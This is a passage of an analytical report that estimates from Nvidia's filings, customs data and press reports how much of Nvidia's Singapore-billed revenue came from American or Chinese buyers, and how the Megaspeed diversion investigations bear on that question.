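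The results below are in billions of dollars and were calculated from the filings, not reported by Nvidia. The last column gives the share of US-billed revenue that would have to be for foreign companies to bring the minimum to zero, if B is also zero.

| Period | Billed to Singapore | Most for US companies | Least for other companies | Least as share of Singapore line | Minimum reaches zero at |
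|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 33% | 8% |
| FY2025 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 7.5 | 31% | 12% |
| First half of FY2025 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 20% | 7% |
| Quarter to October 2024 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 37% | 19% |
| Quarter to January 2025 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 42% | 13% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 45% | 20% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 0.7 | 7% | 3% |

The April 2025 result is the strongest. It would disappear only if a fifth of Nvidia's US billings were for foreign companies. The July result is much weaker, because if even a small share of US billings were for foreign companies, all of the Singapore billings could have been for American ones.

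Between those two quarters, Singapore-billed revenue rose by only $1.1 billion, but the maximum amount that could have come from American companies almost doubled. A single very large buyer may be the reason. Nvidia's largest direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue in the April quarter and 23% in the July quarter, an increase of about $3.7 billion. If this was the same American company in both quarters and it had its invoices sent to Singapore, that increase would explain most of the rise in the maximum, but Nvidia did not give the customer's nationality or billing address.

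### Can the minimum and the 99% statement both be true?

In the May 2025 post *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, the pseudonymous commentator kakashiii111 noticed an apparent conflict before Nvidia published any headquarters figures. kakashiii111 took Nvidia's 99% statement to mean that all $9 billion billed to Singapore was for American customers. Adding that to the revenue billed in the United States gives about $30 billion, or 68% of the total. But Nvidia reported that customers outside the United States accounted for 53% of revenue, which left 47% for American customers.

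Those two numbers were consistent. The 53% was based on billing addresses, so it counted an American company's Singapore invoice as foreign revenue. But the commentator's sum is a good test of the broad reading of the 99% statement. If American companies had accounted for all revenue billed in Singapore and the United States, the US share of April-quarter revenue by headquarters would have been at least 68%. In Nvidia's recast figures, it was 58%. The shortfall is $4.1 billion, the minimum in the table above.

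The narrow reading is still possible, because the missing $4.1 billion could be products other than controlled compute. If "US-based" means headquartered in the United States, and the assumption about American billing holds, controlled compute made up at most $5.0 billion of the $9.0 billion billed to Singapore in the April quarter. The other $4.0 billion or more would have been H20 chips, networking equipment, gaming cards and similar products. Nvidia's worldwide sales that quarter were large enough to cover this amount, with $4.6 billion of H20s and $9.9 billion of products outside data-center compute.

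Server makers can also cause the two figures to differ. If Nvidia counted a Taiwanese company's purchase for an American cloud provider as an American order, the sale would be part of the 99% in one figure and counted under Taiwan in the other. Such orders are common. Nvidia estimated that 86% of its data-center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers in the October 2025 quarter was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

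But Taiwanese server makers can account for only a small part of the April difference unless many of them were billed in the United States or China. Sorting revenue by headquarters raises Taiwan's total by only $0.5 billion, while it raises China's by $4.1 billion.

### How the line might divide

We can estimate a rough range for each group of buyers by making a stronger assumption, that everything billed in the United States, Taiwan and China was for companies headquartered in the same place. The revenue billed in Singapore and the "Other" countries must then consist of whatever those companies bought beyond what was billed at home, plus everything bought by companies from the rest of the world. The ranges below, also calculated from the filings, show how much of each group's purchases could have been billed in Singapore, in billions of dollars.

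| Headquarters of the direct customer | FY2025 | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.4 to 16.2 | 3.3 to 4.9 | 7.6 to 9.4 |
| China (incl. Hong Kong) | 0.1 to 7.9 | 2.5 to 4.1 | 0 to 1.2 |
| Taiwan | 0 to 3.0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Elsewhere, including Singapore | 0 to 4.4 | 0 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.0 |

Under the assumption, customers headquartered in China were billed for at least $2.5 billion in Singapore in the April quarter. They bought $9.7 billion in total, of which at most $5.5 billion was billed in China and at most $1.6 billion, the entire "Other" line, was billed under "Other".

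The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly in all three places, so the true shares could fall outside these ranges. Still, the ranges suggest that American companies were the largest group in FY2025 and the great majority by July 2025. In the April quarter, however, Chinese companies may have accounted for more than a quarter of the Singapore line, and possibly for nearly as much as American companies.

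### Did Chinese companies buy H20 chips through Singapore?

Until 9 April 2025, a Chinese internet company could generally buy H20s through a Singapore subsidiary without Nvidia needing a license. Such a purchase would have counted as Singapore revenue from a non-American buyer. It would not have been diversion, and it would not have affected the 99% figure.

In June 2025, the commentator kakashiii111 concluded from Nvidia's April-quarter revenue figures that Chinese companies had bought at least $1 billion of H20s through Singapore subsidiaries, and guessed that the buyers were ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and billed $5.5 billion to China in total. If it had billed all the H20s to China, only about $900 million of that total would have come from other products. By the commentator's estimate, revenue billed to Singapore rose by $3 billion in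 the same quarter, about twice its usual quarterly increase.

The second half of the argument is weak. The $2.7 billion jump in revenue billed to Singapore followed a $1.4 billion fall the quarter before, so some of it was recovery. The "usual" increase also depends on the period chosen. It averaged about $800 million over the seven quarters to January 2025, but $1.8 billion over the first three quarters of that fiscal year. The three companies named are guesses based on their supposed reasons for using Singapore.

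The first half has held up better. In the July quarter, Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China, yet it billed $2.8 billion there. If all the H20s sold in the April quarter had been billed in China, Nvidia's revenue from other products billed there would have had to triple in three months, from $0.9 billion to $2.8 billion. More likely, a good part of the H20 revenue was billed somewhere else.

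The headquarters figures, which the commentator didn't have, allow a rough estimate of how much. Amounts in this table are in billions of dollars.

| China (incl. Hong Kong) | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by companies headquartered there | 9.7 | 4.0 | −5.7 |
| Revenue billed there | 5.5 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| Difference, billed elsewhere | 4.1 | 1.2 | −2.9 |

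If companies headquartered in China bought all $4.6 billion of the April H20s, and their purchases of other products did not grow in the following quarter, then roughly $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion of the H20s were billed outside China. The lower limit is the $4.6 billion minus the $2.8 billion fall in Chinese billing, which is the most that could have been billed in China. The upper limit is the $2.9 billion fall in the difference. Singapore is the most likely billing location for most of these sales, since the whole "Other" line was only $1.6 billion.

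Both assumptions could be wrong. A Taiwanese server maker may have bought H20s for a Chinese internet company, and Nvidia's headquarters table would count those under Taiwan. Chinese companies' purchases of gaming cards or networking equipment may also have grown. The estimate therefore supports but doesn't prove the idea that H20 sales explain much of the April difference. A list of H20 sales by billing location would confirm or refute it, but Nvidia hasn't published one.

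H20s can't be the whole explanation. Purchases by companies headquartered in China fell by $5.7 billion between the two quarters, $1.1 billion more than all the H20s Nvidia sold in the earlier one, so purchases of other products must have fallen too. Even in the July quarter, when H20 sales to China-based customers had stopped, companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought at least $1.2 billion through addresses in other countries.

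Makers of servers and graphics cards are plausible buyers of the rest. One headquartered in Hong Kong or on the mainland can sell in many countries, as the Chinese company Lenovo does with its servers. If such a company bought gaming processors through a Singapore office for cards it would sell in Europe, Nvidia would have counted the sale under Singapore in the old table and under China in the new one. These companies could also buy networking equipment and other products outside Nvidia's definition of controlled compute. The filings do not show how much any of them bought through Singapore.

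Companies headquartered in China were also billed elsewhere before the April 2025 spike. In FY2024 they bought $12.3 billion, and Nvidia billed $10.3 billion in China, so at least $2.0 billion was billed in other countries. For most of that year, Nvidia could still lawfully sell two other chips made for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, until the October 2023 revision of the controls covered them. Those chips and graphics cards could each have produced the same kind of difference as the H20 did later.

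## How much Nvidia hardware reached Singapore, and where did the rest go?

On 18 February 2025 Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that physical deliveries of Nvidia's products to Singapore came to less than 1% of the company's revenue. The prepared text of his answer, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), gives no period for this figure. Tan gave the period when members asked follow-up questions, according to the ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). It was the quarter in which Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, which Heijmans (2025) identified as the three months to October 2024.

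Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $35.1 billion, so the deliveries were worth less than $351 million. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for $7.7 billion of that revenue. Even if all the deliveries were for those customers, at least $7.3 billion of the Singapore-billed revenue, or 95%, came from hardware that went elsewhere or from software and services.

Tan said the hardware that arrived was mainly for major enterprises and the Singapore government. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, also listed "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies. Tan also said American cloud companies, including Meta, Amazon and Google, accounted for most of the industry demand for advanced chips in Singapore. Nvidia may have billed some of those companies in the United States, in which case it would not have counted those sales in its Singapore revenue.

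Tan based the figure on "our checks and the data that we have on hand". He did not say whether the data were customs declarations, Nvidia's delivery records or something else. In his prepared text, he was also more cautious about the other 21% of revenue. The ministry's checks "indicate" the share that arrived, but the ministry only "understands" that the remainder involved no shipments into Singapore. His statement is better evidence than the ministry's earlier one, which repeated Nvidia's explanation, but weaker than an independent audit.

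### Under 1% and under 2%

Nvidia put shipments to Singapore at no more than 2% of its revenue for FY2025. This is consistent with Singapore's figure, because both are upper limits and Singapore's covers only the October quarter. If deliveries were close to 1% of revenue that quarter, they could have averaged up to 2.4% in the other three without exceeding Nvidia's limit. They could also have been 0.5% all year.

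The two counts may also differ in what they include. Nvidia counts only its own deliveries, so its figure excludes servers that a factory in California builds with Nvidia processors and sends to Singapore. The minister's phrase, "physical delivery of products sold by Nvidia to Singapore", may or may not include those servers.

The following month, K Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said that servers that might contain Nvidia chips had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, Taipei Times (2025) reported. Their final destination was unknown. If Nvidia had delivered the chips to an American factory, those servers would have passed through Singapore without counting toward Nvidia's 2%. They would have counted toward Singapore's 1% only if the ministry was counting imports of finished servers. The percentages are therefore good evidence of Nvidia's own deliveries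 but weaker evidence of how much Nvidia hardware entered the country in total.

### What customs records can add

Customs statistics count shipments by where they travel, regardless of who paid or what address is on Nvidia's invoice. Exporters and importers declare each shipment's product code, its value and the country it is going to or coming from. The table below shows four routes that processors billed in Singapore can take from Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's AI processors are made.

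| Route | Taiwan's exports | Singapore's goods trade |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to Texas | Export to the United States | Nothing |
| Directly to Johor | Export to Malaysia | Nothing |
| To a Taiwanese server factory | Nothing until the finished servers leave | Nothing, unless the servers go to Singapore |
| To Singapore, then by road to Johor | Usually an export to Singapore | Usually an import and a re-export |

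On the first two routes, a Singapore purchasing office buys the processors and resells them while they are outside Singapore. Statisticians call this merchanting, and they record it in a country's balance of payments but not in its imports and exports of goods. Nvidia could therefore bill Singapore addresses for billions of dollars of processors that do not appear in the country's trade statistics. Matching imports would be missing if the invoicing explanation were right, but they would also be missing if a smuggler billed in Singapore had the goods sent straight to Malaysia.

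US export figures similarly rely on the exporter to declare the final destination it knows of when the goods leave. A server that an American company sends to a Singapore buyer counts as an export to Singapore if the company believes it will stay there, even if the buyer moves it to Malaysia a week later.

### Why no product code isolates Nvidia

Countries share the first six digits of their customs codes and add more digits of their own. None of the codes has a category for Nvidia or for AI, and the same processor can fall under different codes depending on what surrounds it. These are the US codes for some related products:

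| Product | US customs code |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of AI servers | 8471.50.0150 |
| Small gaming PC | 8471.50.0150 |
| Nvidia circuit board for mining cryptocurrency | 8473.30.1180 |
| External graphics processor from Taiwan | 8473.30.5100 |

The first code comes from U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling on a rack with 18 trays, each with four graphics processors, two central processors and up to 480 gigabytes of memory. The rack falls in the same category as the PC in the agency's *The tariff classification of a gaming personal computer (PC) from China* (2021). The mining board counts as a computer part, as Bianchi (2026) explains in a note on a trade-court ruling. The last code is from *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit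 from Taiwan* (2025). In another ruling, the agency refused to classify servers imported without processors and memory as complete units. An analyst who counts only complete machines will miss boards sent separately, but adding the codes for parts brings in many goods unrelated to AI.

The GB300 ruling also describes trays that are shipped from Taiwan to Mexico, where workers fit them into racks that Pegatron's Texas company then imports into the United States. The trays and the racks both fall under tariff code 8471.50, so adding Taiwan's exports to Mexico's would count the trays twice. The agency also decided that the finished rack still originates in Taiwan for tariff purposes, so its official origin doesn't show that it came from Mexico. If the buyer of the processors had used a Singapore purchasing office, Nvidia would have counted the sale under Singapore, even though the hardware never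 went there.

Singapore's own chip exports don't help answer the question either. Balakrishnan told parliament that factories there don't make H100s, and the ministry's prepared text describes the local industry as making older types of chips for appliances, cars and industrial equipment.

### The trade totals beside the billing figures

The most useful published series covers graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI, sent from Taiwan to Malaysia. Taiwan exported $4.9 billion of them there in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The numbers are official Taiwanese data but were compiled by kakashiii111, the commentator whose H20 estimate appears above. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives $627 million for February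 and $1.96 billion for March. With April's $2.74 billion, the three-month total is $5.3 billion, over almost the same period as Nvidia's April quarter.

The totals for later dates are broader. *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics September 2025* (2025), from the Taiwanese research center TASC, covers Taiwan's trade in all goods with the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), as do TASC's reports for October, November and December 2025 and for March 2026. The worldwide figure for computers comes from Taiwan's finance ministry, as reported by Taipei Times (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

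| Exports from Taiwan | Period | Value | Singapore-billed revenue, nearest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs to Malaysia | 2024 | 4.9 | 23.7 (FY2025) |
| GPUs to Malaysia | Feb–Apr 2025 | 5.3 | 9.0 (quarter to 27 Apr 2025) |
| All goods to Malaysia | Sep–Nov 2025 | 9.4 | No figure |
| All goods to Singapore | Dec 2025 | 4.4 | No figure |
| Computers, including servers, to all countries | Jan–Feb 2026 | 18.2 | No figure |
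| All goods to ASEAN countries | Mar 2026 | 16.5 | No figure |

Suppose Nvidia billed Singapore addresses for every GPU that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in 2024, and the customs values matched Nvidia's prices. Those GPUs would still account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's Singapore revenue (first row). The share could be higher, because the GPU series may not include complete servers. Still, direct GPU shipments to Malaysia can't explain most of the gap in FY2025.

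In early 2025 the possible share was much larger, at up to 59%. But between an average quarter of 2024 and February to April 2025, GPU exports to Malaysia more than quadrupled, from $1.2 billion to $5.3 billion, while Singapore-billed revenue rose by only about half. If Nvidia had billed all the Malaysian GPUs in Singapore throughout, its other Singapore-billed revenue would have had to fall by about $1 billion while its total sales were rising. That is possible, but it is more likely that Nvidia billed some of the Malaysian shipments in other countries.

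The all-goods totals can't be used for this kind of test because they include everything from memory chips to machine tools and start after Nvidia stopped publishing a Singapore figure. But they show that trade between Taiwan and Southeast Asia was growing fast. Taiwan's exports to Singapore and Malaysia had already set first-half records in 2025, and an official report cited by Taipei Times (2025) attributed the region's growth partly to servers, graphics cards and chips.

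### Do two similar totals describe the same goods?

On 28 August 2025, the day after Nvidia reported its July quarter, the commentator kakashiii111 wrote that over $8 billion of GPUs had gone to Southeast Asian countries, which was "roughly comparable" to Nvidia's revenue from Singapore. The commentator was plainly sceptical of Colette Kress's statement that American customers had bought the hardware billed there, and implied that the Singapore invoices were for the GPUs that went to Southeast Asia.

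The $8 billion is plausible, since Malaysia alone received $6.45 billion from Taiwan in four months. If it covers three months, it equals about four-fifths of the $10.2 billion billed to Singapore in the July quarter. If it covers six, it equals about two-fifths of the $19.2 billion billed in the half-year.

Even an exact match between the two totals would not show that they cover the same goods, because one counts orders by invoice address and the other by destination. For example, an American cloud company could pay in California for $8 billion of GPUs for data centers in Malaysia, while a different company pays in Singapore for $8 billion of GPUs for Texas. Billings to Singapore and shipments to Malaysia would then both total $8 billion, with no goods in common. Based on the totals alone, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to $8 billion.

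A server's export value is also different from Nvidia's revenue because it includes memory, power supplies, cooling and the server maker's margin. If a server maker pays Nvidia $80 for processors and exports the finished machine for $100, then $8 billion of these exports represents $6.4 billion of revenue for Nvidia. Equal totals for server exports and Nvidia's revenue would therefore suggest different quantities of hardware.

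Nvidia's caveat of May 2024, that most shipments behind the Singapore line had gone to the United States or Taiwan, does not refute the commentator. Nvidia could have delivered processors to a Taiwanese factory that then exported them to Malaysia inside servers. Nvidia would count that hardware as a shipment to Taiwan, while Taiwan's customs service would count it as an export to Malaysia. Some overlap between Nvidia's Singapore billings and Taiwan's exports to Malaysia is likely, given that buyers such as Megaspeed had offices in Singapore and data centers in Malaysia. Kress's statement is compatible with such an overlap too, because American cloud companies also build in Southeast Asia. Showing how large the overlap was would require matching invoices with delivery records, order by order.

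### After the first destination

Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, reasoned that at least some of the high-end machines that reach Malaysia end up in data centers there, whose main customers, according to media reports, are Chinese. In that case, a Chinese company can use the processors without the hardware entering China.

Other shipments are re-exported, meaning they enter a country and leave again largely unchanged. Malaysia's re-exports rose 35% in the year to December 2025, to 38.2 billion ringgit (about $9 billion), a quarter of all exports that month, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia (2026). These figures cover goods of every kind, and the largest increase in Malaysia's total exports was to the United States, so the rise doesn't measure diversion. But re-exports mean that import figures alone can't show how much hardware is installed in Malaysia. Epoch AI, a research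 group, cites a Bloomberg investigation suggesting that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported from Nvidia. Finding such a gap requires comparing import records with the chips in the data centers.

### The controls of November 2026

In November 2026 the United States made Singapore and Malaysia restricted destinations for the first time since Nvidia's AI sales took off. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a license to send advanced processors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau, which runs the export controls, said these countries had a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

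The rule took effect on 19 November, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also covers computing power sold over the internet. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centers already above that limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The agency exempted the kind of recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

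Like the earlier controls, the rule does not depend on the invoice address. When Nvidia bills an order in Singapore, processors for a data center in Texas need no license under the new country requirement. Those for an American cloud company in Johor are exempt if the exporter reports them, but those for a Singapore-owned company there need a license.

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers that use its chips to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule. The American server makers Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt also applied to the American companies that the rule exempts. If the report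 is right, Nvidia has some control over where its partners send finished servers, a stage that its published shipping figures left out.

The Financial Times' sources did not know whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment, and no report of shipments resuming had appeared by early December 2026.

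## Would chips diverted to China have shown up in the Singapore figure?

If Nvidia's customers had their invoices sent to Singapore, there would be a large gap between billing and shipment whether or not some of them also diverted controlled chips to China. In both cases Nvidia invoices a Singapore office and delivers the hardware to another country, so we can infer very little about diversion from the gap alone.

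### How much evidence is the gap?

An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that buyers billed in Singapore diverted a lot of hardware. The table shows how far each observation should move that estimate. All the probabilities are invented.

| Observation | Probability without diversion | Probability with diversion | New estimate |
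|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the hardware billed in Singapore went elsewhere | 95% | 97% | 30% |
| The same, judged by someone who thinks purchasing offices are rare | 20% | 97% | 68% |
| Inspectors find far fewer chips in a buyer's data centers than it imported | 5% | 50% | 81% |

The new estimate comes from multiplying the starting odds, 30 to 70, by the ratio of the probability with diversion to the probability without it. In the first row that ratio is 1.02, which raises the estimate from 30% to 30.4%. In the last row the ratio is 10.

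The second row may explain much of the disagreement over Nvidia's figures. The gap between billing and shipment looks very suspicious to a reader who has never heard of a regional purchasing office, but an accountant who has worked with several will barely notice it. The accountant's view is better supported, because both Intel and Nvidia were billing large sums to Singapore before there were any AI chip controls to evade.

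Diversion can also make the gap smaller. If a buyer billed in Singapore has Nvidia deliver chips to a warehouse there and later sends them on, Nvidia counts them as a shipment to Singapore, so the billing and shipment locations match. A small gap would therefore not have ruled out diversion.

### What the billing table would record

Suppose a Singapore company ends up with $100 million of servers containing $80 million of Nvidia processors. How Nvidia records the sale depends on who bought the processors from it.

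| Kind of sale | What Nvidia's billing table records | What the table leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells directly to the Singapore company | $80 million under Singapore | Any later movement of the chips |
| The company buys servers from a maker billed in Taiwan or the United States | $80 million under Taiwan or the United States | The Singapore company and its $100 million payment |
| The company resells the servers after delivery | Only the original sale | The resale, its price and the new owner |
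| The company keeps the servers and rents out their computing power | Only the original sale | The rent and the company using the chips |

Only the direct sale necessarily adds to the Singapore line. It adds the same $80 million whether the buyer installs the processors in Malaysia for a local bank or sends them on to China.

In the second kind of sale, the line stays at zero unless the server maker has its own purchasing office in Singapore. If it does, the $80 million appears under Singapore regardless of the end customer's address.

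Resale after delivery is the hardest form of diversion to see in Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia has already been paid and may know nothing about the second buyer. One example may be the servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, over which Singapore is prosecuting several people for fraud. Dell and Super Micro made the servers, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

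Remote rental differs from the others in both law and accounting. The chips stay in one place while a customer in China uses them over the internet. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that Chinese companies could until recently get computing power this way because earlier US rules did not fully cover it. The November 2026 rule now requires licenses for some of the largest arrangements. Renting chips that never move is not diversion, although it gives a Chinese company much of the same benefit.

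Smugglers could therefore have moved $10 billion of servers to China without increasing Nvidia's reported Singapore revenue, if they had bought from server makers billed in Taiwan. It is also possible that all $23.7 billion reported for Singapore in FY2025 came from American cloud companies buying through their purchasing offices there.

### The company at the center of the investigations

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best test of this reasoning because so much about its business is public. It began in 2015 as a Chinese games business called 7Road International, with links to state-backed investors, according to *Nvidia's Singapore ties and chip order outlook*. It took the name Megaspeed in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited owned it and Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, led it. That November, ownership passed to Swiftdata, whose founder, a Singaporean businessman, also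 became Megaspeed's director.

Megaspeed buys or orders Nvidia servers, leases space for them in data centers in Southeast Asia and sells the computing power. One of its largest customers is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

### Whom Megaspeed bought from

The published accounts describe Megaspeed buying mainly from server makers. It bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips soon after it started in 2023, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Inspur is a large Chinese server maker that the United States put on its Entity List in 2023.

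Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed, point to the same kind of supplier. The largest hardware orders came from its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which ordered from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership links to Inspur. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists these orders:

| Order from Aivres | Listed value | Price per processor |
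|---|---|---|
| 2,362 servers with H100 processors | $578 million | $30,600 |
| 2,248 servers with H200 processors | $547 million | $30,400 |
| 1,088 servers with H100 processors | $265 million | $30,400 |
| 818 servers with H200 processors | $199 million | $30,400 |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | $44,800 |
| Components for the GB300 modules | $136 million | |

The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that each H100 or H200 server has eight processors, the usual number, and that each GB300 module is a rack of 72. The orders total about $2.5 billion. Reuters could not establish which of them Aivres fulfilled.

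The records list one sizeable hardware deal by the Singapore company itself, a $42 million supplement for 166 units of the H800, one of Nvidia's earlier chips for China. They don't name the seller, but even if it was Nvidia, the deal was tiny compared with the orders from Aivres.

None of this rules out direct sales. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), US investigators asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed. That wording could mean that Nvidia made both kinds of sale or that the investigators didn't yet know which kind it had made. But no published account identifies a large order that Megaspeed placed directly with Nvidia.

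### Five figures for the size of the business

Estimates of Megaspeed's dealings run from $2 billion to more than $13 billion, largely because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Nvidia chips bought, mostly through Inspur's American subsidiary | From 2023 |
| $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion | Nvidia hardware acquired, including over 136,000 GPUs | Since 2023 |
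| At least $7.5 billion | Nvidia chips that reportedly went to China | About three years |
| Nearly $12 billion | Purchases cited in the letter published by the Senate Finance Committee | March 2024 to June 2025 |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts, deposits, loans and other entries in internal records | 2024 and 2025 |

The second figure is from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. The figure implies a price of roughly $34,000 to $35,000 per GPU, which is plausible for complete servers of mixed types.

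The largest figure is the least useful as a measure of purchases. It includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*. The entries for Apex, among the biggest, total about $5.6 billion. Of that, $3.6 billion is two refundable deposits recorded in March 2025 for 1,055 systems, at least 440 of them with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Another $1.9 billion or so is for Malaysian data-center space, and about $340 million is for deals between Megaspeed's own companies.

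Some machines may also appear twice. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million, and Apex signed a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 computing modules. The matching number suggests that the first entry is Megaspeed's purchase of the servers and the second is its sale of their computing power.

### The claim that $7.5 billion of chips went to China

The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* makes the most serious published allegation, valuing the chips shipped at $7.5 billion or more. Rogelberg attributes the shipments to Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports that the shipments totaled 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s.

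The two numbers imply $31,250 per chip, close to the roughly $30,500 that Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres for each processor in a finished server. This suggests that the $7.5 billion is the value of servers, in which case Nvidia's own revenue from the chips was lower.

Megaspeed can't have sent 240,000 chips to China if it acquired only 136,000 GPUs. Either the count of 136,000 is far too low, perhaps because it leaves out purchases through partners, or The Information's figure of 240,000 includes chips bought by other companies.

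Megaspeed's internal records don't show who finally used the computing power or whether any hardware reached China. The agreements with Apex are for the use of chips in data centers outside China, so they look like rental. Alibaba could therefore have paid Megaspeed billions of dollars without any chips entering China, but the agreements don't show that all the chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

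Counting the hardware is a better test, and the counts so far have raised doubts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found Nvidia's tally of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 short. At the Aivres price, 50,000 processors would be worth about $1.5 billion. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators. Two of those operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

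An inspection can find fewer chips than expected for innocent reasons, such as chips waiting in a warehouse or an incomplete list of sites. But without diversion, such a shortage is much less likely than a gap between billing and shipment, so it is far stronger evidence of diversion.

### What the two governments have found

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export-control violations, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for the sales records. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

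On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. The Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and denies that its subsidiary diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

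Singapore has a separate inquiry under its own law. In February 2025, police and customs officers began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations.

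In February 2026 the police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences relating to those declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing information she knew to be inaccurate about her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The ministry said that Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, although Rogelberg reported that the authorities had not found sufficient evidence of it. The police finding applies only to Huang, and in November 2026 the police were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

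Singapore's evidence is limited because the most important events would have happened in other countries. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said of the fraud prosecution in March 2025, "We have no visibility beyond our borders", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*. The ministry says it has repeatedly asked the US authorities for help getting information from the server maker Supermicro and has received little. The two cases may also be connected. Reporter World's *Nvidia chip network* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that links one of the men charged with fraud to Megaspeed.

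Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 15 November 2026 it said its business was "legitimate and lawful" and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If outsiders could check the census, it might resolve the question of the missing hardware better than any revenue figure.

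### Was Megaspeed part of the Singapore line?

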